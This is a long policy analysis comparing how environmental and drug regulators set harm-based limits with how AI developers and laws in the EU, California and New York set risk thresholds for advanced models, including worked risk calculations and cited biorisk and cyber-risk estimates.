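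The second stage has been slower. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* (2002) predicted that EPA would probably miss its deadlines for examining the remaining risk. It also questioned whether the program was feasible, because the data were poor and the methods for assessing risk were in doubt. Much the same difficulties had held up the original program. Makers of synthetic organic chemicals, for example, had been subject to a technology standard since 1994, but EPA did not issue its final rule on their remaining risk until December 2006.

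The advantage of postponing the harm question was that plants near the bottom of the range had to clean up while EPA was still estimating the risks. Before 1990, most toxic pollutants had no federal standard while the argument continued. However, people living near the most dangerous plants had to wait for the protection that the health test would have given them.

Recent changes have weakened parts of the system, but the statute still contains the benchmark of the best-performing 12%, the review of remaining risk and the 1 in a million trigger. In 2025 Congress repealed a rule that had stopped some large sources of especially persistent pollutants from moving to weaker standards after they cut their emissions. In 2026 EPA repealed a rule under its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which cover power plants, and the Senate declined to take up a resolution against the repeal.

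### Two numbers for drinking water

For drinking water, the law requires EPA to publish both a goal based on harm and a limit based on feasibility. EPA sets the goal at a level where it expects no harm, with a margin of safety and without regard to cost. It sets the limit, which water suppliers must meet, as close to the goal as is feasible. For vinyl chloride, the goal is zero and the limit is 2 parts per billion. In another 1987 case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit upheld goals of zero for five known or probable carcinogens. A limit of zero on air emissions would have been ruinous, but EPA could adopt a goal of zero for drinking water without closing anything, because suppliers don't have to reach it. As with Anthropic's two lists of safeguards, the public can see the gap between the goal and the limit, but EPA must also keep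 that gap as small as is feasible.

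## How were limits on drug safety anchored?

Drug regulators use agreed formulas to limit contaminants in medicines according to the harm they could do. They judge a medicine as a whole by weighing its risks against its benefits, so the tolerable risk depends on what the medicine treats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both methods, and feasibility affects each.

### Solvents: start from a harmless dose

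Manufacturers use solvents to make drugs and can't remove every trace of them. The traces do nothing for the patient. The limits come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. ICH's *Impurities* (2024) is the current version of a guideline from 1997. For solvents that are toxic but not bad enough to avoid altogether, it sets a permitted daily exposure (PDE):

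PDE = (no-effect dose × 50 kg) ÷ (F1 × F2 × F3 × F4 × F5)

The no-effect dose is the dose per kilogram of body weight at which researchers saw no effect in the most relevant animal study. As an extra precaution, ICH assumes a patient weighs 50 kilograms, less than most adults. The five factors allow for what researchers cannot learn from the animal study.

| Factor | What it allows for | Value |
|---|---|---|
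| F1 | Differences between species | From 2 for dogs to 12 for mice |
| F2 | Differences between people | 10 |
| F3 | Short studies | From 1 (at least half the animal's lifetime) to 10 |
| F4 | Severe effects, such as cancer or birth defects | 1 to 10 |
| F5 | Studies that found no harmless dose | Up to 10 |

Only F1 comes from a calculation. ICH assumes an animal's surface area is proportional to its weight to the power 0.67, so small animals have more surface per kilogram. A 28-gram mouse has about 12 times as much surface per kilogram as a 50-kilogram person, from (50 ÷ 0.028)^0.33. The other factors are conventions similar to those the World Health Organization uses for chemicals in the environment. F2, for example, is 10 for every solvent.

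ICH gives the example of acetonitrile. Mice showed no effect at 50.7 milligrams per kilogram a day in a study that lasted only 13 weeks. ICH calculates the limit as 50.7 × 50 ÷ (12 × 10 × 5 × 1 × 1), or about 4.2 milligrams a day. This anchors the limit to harm without specifying a probability, because ICH looks for a dose that should harm nobody and adds a margin, much as EPA does when it sets air quality standards.

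ICH has changed these limits substantially in response to new evidence. It cut the limit for tetrahydrofuran from 121 milligrams a day to 7.2 after the solvent caused tumours in rats and mice. For another solvent, N-methylpyrrolidone, the producers submitted a two-year rat study, and in 2000 ICH's experts agreed to raise the limit from 48 milligrams to 207. Members of the group then presented a study in which rats exposed to the solvent in the womb were slower to solve difficult tasks. The experts didn't know whether the effect was permanent and chose to be cautious, and ICH eventually set the limit at 5.3 milligrams.

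Feasibility matters mostly below the limit. ICH wants manufacturers to remove solvents as far as possible, and it publishes a standard concentration for each one. A manufacturer may exceed that concentration if the total daily dose stays within the PDE, but only after reducing the solvent to "the practical minimum". This is close to ALARP, with a limit based on harm and a duty to go lower where practical. In exceptional cases, a company that has tried everything can ask to exceed the PDE, but it must show that the drug's benefits justify doing so.

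### Mutagens: one extra cancer in 100,000

Regulators generally assume that any dose of a DNA-damaging impurity carries some cancer risk, so they must decide how much risk to accept. ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7, sets the acceptable risk at one extra cancer for every 100,000 people who take the drug daily for life. For a DNA-damaging impurity that nobody has tested for cancer, this becomes a default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day.

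The default limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for untested mutagens comes from animal studies of other carcinogens. For each one, toxicologists took the dose that gave tumours to half the animals, using the most sensitive species and part of the body, and drew a straight line from that dose down to a very small risk. Most untested mutagens should pose no more than the accepted risk at that limit.

ICH does not derive its figure, a 1 in 100,000 increase in cancer risk, from anything else. It calls the increase small compared with people's overall lifetime risk of cancer, which is more than 1 in 3. The figure lies between EPA's presumptive ceiling for toxic air pollutants (1 in 10,000) and EPA's goal (1 in 1 million). ICH also warns that the number is "highly hypothetical" and that the real increase is probably much smaller, because each step of the calculation is conservative.

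The accepted risk also depends on benefit. In early trials, when nobody yet knows whether the drug works, ICH accepts only one extra cancer per million people. It allows exceptions for severe disease, short life expectancy or a lack of other treatments.

M7 allows patients who take a drug for a shorter time to have more of the impurity each day. A lifetime at 1.5 micrograms a day adds up to 38.3 milligrams, and M7 treats this as a total that patients can take in over a shorter period. The limit is 10 micrograms a day for treatments of one to ten years, 20 for one to twelve months and 120 for less than a month. Spreading the lifetime total over one year would give about 105 micrograms a day rather than 20, so the limits for shorter treatments include a further margin.

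### The limit for NDMA

M7's default does not cover nitrosamines, a family that includes some very potent carcinogens. Regulators instead calculate a separate limit for each nitrosamine where they have the data. The best known, NDMA, turned up in the blood-pressure drug valsartan in June 2018 and later in other medicines.

FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024) shows the calculation. A daily dose of 0.0959 milligrams per kilogram gives tumours to half of rats, a risk of 1 in 2. Dividing the dose by 50,000 brings the risk down to 1 in 100,000, if risk falls in proportion to dose. Multiplying by a body weight of 50 kilograms gives the daily limit:

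0.0959 ÷ 50,000 × 50 = 0.0000959 milligrams, or about 96 nanograms

Each step of the calculation is explicit, so critics can identify which one they dispute. FDA used rat data because rats are more sensitive than mice; the mouse data would have given a limit of 189 nanograms. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, cites a range of 145 to 215 nanograms from a method that uses more of the animal data.

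The largest disagreement is over whether the straight line between dose and cancer risk holds at small doses. The body can repair some DNA damage, so NDMA may cause no cancer below a threshold dose. *Risk characterization of N-nitrosodimethylamine in pharmaceuticals* assumes such a threshold. It starts from 29,000 nanograms per kilogram, a cautious estimate of the dose that gives tumours to an extra 10% of animals, and divides by a safety factor of 250 to get a limit of 5,800 nanograms a day. A straight line from the same starting dose would give 145 nanograms a day. The two assumptions therefore give limits that differ 40-fold, although nobody in the dispute is proposing that patients accept a higher risk of cancer.

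European regulators used the straight-line model as a precaution where it made limits stricter, but would not rely on it to permit higher doses for short treatments. Ruepp, Frötschl and colleagues (2021), in *The EU Response to the Presence of Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicines*, explain that a brief, high dose might overwhelm the body's ability to repair DNA. Using the model selectively is defensible when the science is uncertain, but it makes the true risk at the limit even harder to state.

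FDA also limits the combined risk when a drug contains several nitrosamines. In one of its examples, three impurities reach 45%, 43% and 16% of their separate limits. Each would be acceptable alone, but the drug fails because the total exceeds 100%. A combined limit like this prevents many small increases from adding up to a large risk, whereas comparisons of marginal risk can allow it.

### Temporary limits to avoid shortages

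The NDMA recalls left some blood-pressure drugs in short supply. When later tests found nitrosamines in more medicines, the FDA sometimes let manufacturers temporarily exceed the normal limits.

Varenicline, which Pfizer sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. In 2021 Pfizer found that it contained a nitrosamine, which FDA (2021) had limited to 37 nanograms a day. According to the UCSF Smoking Cessation Leadership Center (2021), some lots contained 150 to 470 nanograms per tablet. Pfizer eventually recalled all its tablets. To keep the drug available, FDA accepted up to 185 nanograms a day in tablets from certain manufacturers, including a Canadian company whose tablets it had not approved for the American market. FDA ended this allowance in May 2022, once it was confident that manufacturers could supply enough varenicline within the normal limit.

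A year after the varenicline recalls, a different nitrosamine appeared in sitagliptin, a drug for type 2 diabetes. The limit was again 37 nanograms a day, but FDA (2022) temporarily accepted up to 246.7, deciding case by case which batches manufacturers could sell. FDA didn't explain the figure in its notice, but 246.7 is 37 × 10 ÷ 1.5, the same increase that M7 allows for treatments lasting one to ten years. FDAnews reported in *Merck Finds Causes of Nitrosamine in Diabetes Drugs* that Merck, the manufacturer, later found the cause of the impurity.

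In these decisions, FDA raised the limit after manufacturers couldn't meet it, but its argument was mostly about harm rather than feasibility. It said that the benefits of stopping smoking outweighed the cancer risk from the impurity, and that people with diabetes could be in danger if they stopped taking sitagliptin without medical advice. A limit can do more damage than the impurity would if it removes a useful drug from pharmacies.

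A drug shortage can do far more harm than an impurity above the permitted limit. As a rough example, suppose 100,000 people spend a year taking a drug that contains five times the permitted amount of a nitrosamine. At the limit, the theoretical cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 over 70 years, or 1 in 7 million a year. At five times the limit it is 1 in 1.4 million a year, so the extra impurity would cause about 0.06 cancers in the whole group. A shortage that led to a single death would be much worse.

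The heartburn drug ranitidine is a good test of the two explanations. It too contained NDMA, and levels in some products rose during storage, which made the problem hard to fix. FDA asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine in April 2020. Patients had other heartburn drugs, so they lost little. Four months later FDA found nitrosamines in two antibiotics for tuberculosis and let companies keep selling them to avoid a shortage. If FDA had considered only feasibility, it would have had as much reason to tolerate the impurity in ranitidine. European regulators similarly accept higher limits only in exceptional cases, such as critical medicines with few alternatives, and only after comparing benefit and risk.

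### When temporary limits last

The harm argument is weaker for some current limits. The table compares the two cases above with four of the temporary limits in FDA's *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits*, which FDA updated in summer 2026.

| Drug | Normal limit, nanograms a day | Temporary limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline (smoking), 2021–22 | 37 | 185 | 5-fold |
| Sitagliptin (diabetes), from 2022 | 37 | 246.7 | 7-fold |
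| Rifampin (tuberculosis), 2026 | 400 | 3,000 | 8-fold |
| Ciprofloxacin (infections), 2026 | 1,500 | 12,000 | 8-fold |
| Fluoxetine (depression), 2026 | 100 | 7,200 | 72-fold |
| Protriptyline (depression), 2026 | 26.5 | 3,000 | 113-fold |

For varenicline, FDA could argue that the exposure was short. A standard course lasts 12 weeks, and at 185 nanograms a day a patient would take in less than 2% of what the normal limit allows over a lifetime. But many people take antidepressants for years, and a fluoxetine patient taking in 7,200 nanograms a day would use up the lifetime allowance in 355 days. FDA doesn't plan to reassess the 7,200-nanogram limit until August 2027. Few patients will take in that much, since the figure assumes the highest dose and tablets right at the limit. The cancer risk is also theoretical, while untreated depression is a serious and immediate danger. Still, FDA hasn't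 published a comparison of the two harms for each drug, so outsiders can't tell whether 7,200 was the most that patients could safely tolerate or the lowest level that manufacturers could achieve.

FDA openly considers feasibility when it sets deadlines. It considers how hard a fix will be and whether it could cause shortages, so a company that must reformulate a drug may get longer than one that only needs new packaging. FDA had asked companies to submit the changes needed to control one large group of nitrosamines by August 2025. That June, it acknowledged that the date was "not achievable" for all the drugs affected and allowed more time. Another FDA document goes further and includes the resources needed to fix the contamination among the factors for judging its safety.

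The normal limits have changed too. FDA had no cancer data on the varenicline and sitagliptin impurities, so it based both limits on similar chemicals. Since 2023 it has sorted many untested nitrosamines into potency categories by structure. That method sets the limit for varenicline's impurity at 400 nanograms a day, more than twice the emergency limit of 2021. Some of the lots with excess impurity might now pass, since two tablets a day at 150 nanograms each come to 300. The sitagliptin limit has risen from 37 to 100 nanograms a day.

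These changes helped an industry that had complained about the limits. Medicines for Europe's *Review of Nitrosamine drug substance related impurities in Pharma report* (2023) called many of them "unworkable" and warned that recalls were leaving patients without essential medicines. But FDA applied the new method to hundreds of chemicals at once, and it changed its estimate of how dangerous each chemical was while keeping the accepted risk at 1 in 100,000. When an AI developer loosens a capability threshold, outsiders usually can't tell whether it has lowered its estimate of the danger or accepted more risk, because it has not said how much risk it accepts.

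### Judging a whole drug

American law requires a drug to be safe and effective before the FDA approves it. No effective drug is free of risk, so the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will use it. The agency judges each drug separately and has no general numerical limit on risk. Regulators can set a fixed limit for an impurity because it has no benefits to weigh against its risks.

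FDA did set a numerical safety limit for one group of drugs, those that treat type 2 diabetes. It had approved rosiglitazone (Avandia) in 1999 because the drug lowered blood sugar. Heart disease is a leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes, but the trials were not designed to measure it. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic pooled 42 trials and found that patients on rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack.

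The estimate rested on only 158 heart attacks. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no increase in the odds to nearly a doubling. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had a larger trial under way. Its results, reported in 2009, showed no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, but too few participants had heart attacks to settle whether rosiglitazone raised that risk. The FDA severely restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after independent researchers re-examined the trial's records.

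In December 2008, before the dispute ended, FDA told companies to show that new diabetes drugs did not raise cardiovascular risk by an unacceptable amount. The test used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug divided by the rate among other patients.

| Upper end of the interval before approval | Consequence |
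|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The data do not support approval, so the company needs a larger trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | FDA may approve the drug, but the company must show in a later trial that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

The FDA also looked at the central estimate. A drug that appeared to raise risk by 50% would not be reassuring, even if the upper end of the confidence interval for the risk ratio was just under 1.8.

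### Why two numbers?

The gap between 1.8 and 1.3 is largely a matter of feasibility. A trial can rule out a small increase in risk only if many patients have heart attacks or strokes during it. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of events needed to rule out a risk ratio B is roughly:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² ÷ (ln B)²

With a 95% confidence interval and a 90% chance of success if the drug has no effect on risk, a trial needs about 122 events to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 and about 611 to rule out 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the smaller trial requires about 6,100 patient-years and the larger one more than 30,000, or roughly 10,000 patients followed for three years. Requiring the larger trial before approval would have kept useful drugs from patients for years, so FDA accepted weaker evidence at first and demanded stronger evidence later.

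Even a ratio of 1.3 is a loose limit compared with the one for NDMA. For patients with a yearly risk of 2%, it would mean 6 extra events per 1,000 people a year, about 40,000 times the theoretical yearly cancer risk at the NDMA limit. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because 1.3 is the worst case a trial has to exclude and most drugs that pass will be much safer. Patients also get a benefit in return for the risk. But FDA could not have demanded anything like 1 in 100,000, since no trial is large enough to detect so small an increase. The NDMA limit can be that strict only because regulators calculate it from animal data and never have to observe the risk in people.

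### What the trials found

More than a dozen large trials followed, and none found that a new diabetes drug raised the overall risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. In the saxagliptin trial, published in 2013, the risk ratio was 1.00, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.12. The same trial found 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure, which a smaller study could easily have missed.

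FDA introduced the rule to detect harm, but it also produced some of the best evidence of benefit in diabetes care by showing that some drugs protect the heart. In 2015, a trial of empagliflozin in about 7,000 patients with heart disease found 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths than with a placebo. A year later, a trial of liraglutide found 13% fewer major cardiovascular events.

FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020 because the trials had not found the increase in risk it had feared. Its draft replacement dropped the two ratios but asked companies for broader safety data, including at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment with the new drug and more patients who are older or have heart or kidney disease. FDA's outside advisers had been closely divided in 2018, voting 10 to 9 to keep a requirement to rule out excess cardiovascular risk.

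This is a clearer case of learning about harm than most revisions by AI developers. The FDA had said in advance what would count as too much risk, companies had measured it in many thousands of patients, and the FDA relaxed the requirement after seeing the results. But the results don't prove that the rule was unnecessary. Companies may have abandoned riskier drugs early because they expected them to fail, and a new type of drug could carry a danger that the earlier ones did not.

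### Cancer drugs

Regulators accept far greater risks from cancer drugs. Doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug, can permanently damage the heart. According to its American label, the chance is 1 to 2% at a total dose of 300 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and 6 to 20% at 500 milligrams. The lowest of those figures is a thousand times the cancer risk that ICH accepts from an impurity. FDA would not approve a heartburn drug with such a side effect, but doxorubicin can prolong or save the lives of people with cancer.

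The limits on impurities also loosen for some drugs. M7 does not apply to drugs for advanced cancer, so their manufacturers don't have to keep the risk from mutagenic impurities within 1 in 100,000. For other diseases, ICH makes an exception if the drug itself damages DNA at the doses patients take, because the impurity would add little to the risk they already face. AI developers use the same reasoning when they argue from marginal risk. But patients on such a drug accept that risk in exchange for treatment, whereas people exposed to a rival's unsafe model may get nothing in return.

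## Could AI thresholds be derived from a tolerable level of harm, and does any law require it?

Drug regulators choose a tolerable cancer risk and work back to a permitted dose. An AI developer could likewise choose a tolerable risk of catastrophe and work back to the capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Researchers have proposed ways to do this since 2024, and several have put numbers on parts of the calculation. The European Union, California and New York have laws on the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws sets a tolerable probability of catastrophe.

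### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company start with a risk threshold. It might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The company then uses threat modelling, this time with likelihoods, to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding what to do with a particular model.

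One advantage of deriving thresholds from a tolerable level of harm is that a company can apply the same limit, in deaths or dollars, to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Capability thresholds chosen separately for each may allow far more risk in one area than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an expensive model ready, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

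Koessler and colleagues would not yet base decisions on risk estimates alone, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable. There is a lack of past accidents to base them on, and knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different people make the estimates for each step towards an attack, so that nobody controls the final figure.

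They therefore suggest milder consequences for crossing a risk threshold, such as telling the board or a regulator, or running more tests. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but it leaves a large loophole, because a company can always find a reason to distrust estimates this uncertain.

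The tolerable level is also hard to choose. Regulators in other industries have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, weighed costs against benefits or, most often, copied one another. Copying offers little guidance, because the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary widely. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, is among the most lenient.

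How strict a limit should be also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once limited each of three rocket-launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer with separate limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have to make each one stricter than a single limit covering all three.

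### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, sets out a more detailed scheme. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity per year. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can set a maximum probability for a described event instead. The paper's example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

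The developer then turns this tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair has a key risk indicator, which tracks danger, usually through a capability test, and a key control indicator, which tracks how well the safeguards work, for instance by how often jailbreaks succeed. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, needs security at RAND's level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

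Setting any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice safeguards "tend to be a given", leaving capability as the quantity a developer can vary. As in METR's original proposal, better safeguards raise the capability threshold but leave the tolerance unchanged, and a developer that can't reach the required level of safeguards must pause development.

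### An invented calculation

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 × 1/100,000 × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. In practice, an attack would succeed in about one year out of a hundred, and no one would die in the other years.

Now a developer releases a model that multiplies an attacker's chance of success by u. Its safeguards block a share b of the attackers, who are left with their original chance. Expected deaths become:

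100 × [b + (1 − b) × u] = 100 + 100 × (u − 1)(1 − b)

The second term is the harm the model adds. If society will tolerate 10 added deaths a year, (u − 1)(1 − b) must not exceed 0.1. The table shows the largest u that meets this limit.

| Share of attackers blocked (b) | 1,000 attackers a year | 10,000 attackers a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 11 | 2 |

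The capability limit depends heavily on the safeguards. A developer that expects to block 95% of attackers can release a model that triples their chance of success. If the safeguards block only half of them, the same model adds 100 deaths a year, ten times the tolerable number. A capability threshold without a stated assumption about safeguards therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of risk.

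Uncertainty about the inputs can also make the result very imprecise. If there could be from 300 to 3,000 attackers, and the safeguards might block 90% or 99% of them, the largest acceptable u is between 1.3 and 34. The low end would rule out a model that barely helps attackers, while the high end would allow one that makes them dozens of times more likely to succeed. A cautious developer would use the low end, but its threshold would mostly reflect how pessimistic it was about the inputs.

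The tolerance in this example is not especially strict. Ten added deaths a year equal an extra 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The British figure for much smaller transport accidents is 1 in 10,000. If society allowed only that much extra chance here, the limit on (u − 1)(1 − b) would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. With 95% of attackers blocked, u could again be no more than 1.2.

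The limit has to apply to added deaths. The toll without AI is already 100, so a limit of 10 on the total would forbid even a harmless model. Koessler and colleagues also prefer to limit the increase when AI worsens an existing danger. They would measure it in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

### What numbers do real risk models reach?

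Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made this kind of calculation for one threat, a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He estimated how many people have relevant training, how many could make a virus and avoid being stopped, how many would try, how likely the virus would be to spread, and how many people it would kill.

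He then assumed that AI had crossed a threshold at which, in a controlled trial, it enables an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He estimated that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to carry out the attack would grow elevenfold, but the risk would grow only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he thinks are less likely to try.

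Righetti's 90% range for the higher death toll runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000. Righetti valued the added deaths at about $100 billion a year and concluded that this would be severe harm under OpenAI's framework. But that framework describes the size of a single disaster, and his figure is a yearly average that includes the many years without one. An average that high is a much stronger reason for concern than the possibility of a single disaster of that size.

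*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put it at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

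Applied to the invented example, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. Part of that protection would come from DNA companies, so an AI developer could not promise the full reduction alone. The remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points would still mean at least 100 expected deaths a year.

Experts have made large errors in both directions when estimating the inputs. Most experts in the 2025 study thought that no model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In a laboratory trial run by the nonprofit Active Site that summer, however, AI helped much less than forecasters expected. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that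 5.2% of those with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had predicted 27% with AI and 12% with only the internet.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026. The forecasts are still useful for judging how well anyone could derive a threshold. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. A limit calculated from 1% would be 200 times stricter than one calculated from 0.005%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. In their judgement, then, a developer that took u directly from a laboratory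 trial would overstate the risk.

Researchers have done similar work for cyberattacks. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts used Cybench results to estimate probabilities. An expert who learned that a model could solve a particular task might raise their estimate of the chance of successfully creating malware by 5%. Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the approach to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

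They estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine cases. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine human experts also gave estimates, and they sometimes predicted an increase more than ten times as large as the language models did. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. In the invented example, the number of attackers was the input that cut the limit from 3 to 1.2.

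Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think publishing the numbers is useful because it lets experts identify where they disagree, which is difficult when a company describes a risk only as "low" or "acceptable". Their models also leave out how defenders might respond, which could change the results considerably.

### What experts want from thresholds

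In autumn 2024, researchers from the OECD, the University of Oxford and GovAI surveyed experts on how to set thresholds for advanced AI (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

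| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

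These answers are close to Koessler and colleagues' position, though participants supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds less than using them directly. The average answer on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should face a strict ban was exactly 0. Participants also agreed that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13), which means many doubted that anyone could yet specify the safeguards in SaferAI's pairs.

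People in the private sector were less willing to derive capability thresholds from risk, rating the idea −0.08 on average, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Only about 25 of the 116 people who finished the survey worked in the private sector, so this gap is suggestive at best. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was.

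### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale catastrophes. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the text reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, its signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to using them to decide whether to develop or release a model.

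CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define measurable risk tiers in advance, in terms of model capabilities. A company therefore can't raise its tolerance just because a finished model is more dangerous than expected. But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Code has the form of a harm anchor, but it leaves R\* to the company, which can describe a capability instead of giving a probability.

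The Code also bases its requirements partly on what is feasible. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. This requirement tightens as methods improve. The Code's combined requirements resemble the American rules on toxic air pollutants, which require both good technology and a check on the remaining risk, but the American regulator uses published figures for that check.

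Companies have had more reason to take the Code seriously since August 2, 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, from Tech Policy Press, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed, but the AI Act still applies to it.

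The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, commission independent tests and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, expanded these powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office could use them against a company that ignored its own criteria. Showing that the criteria were too lax would be harder, because the Code sets no tolerable probability of harm to compare them with.

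### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against those thresholds and apply safeguards. They must follow the framework, explain any significant change to it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

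The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That is far below the level of harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material or how much risk a developer may accept. A company could comply whether it accepted a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe or a 1 in a million chance.

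New York came closer to basing a threshold on harm. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill did not quantify "unreasonable" either, but a court could have overruled a developer's interpretation of it.

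Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the ban with publishing and reporting duties much like California's, and set January 1, 2027 as the starting date.

### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to satisfy the European Code and California's law. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm, but it publishes neither the estimates nor the probability it would accept.

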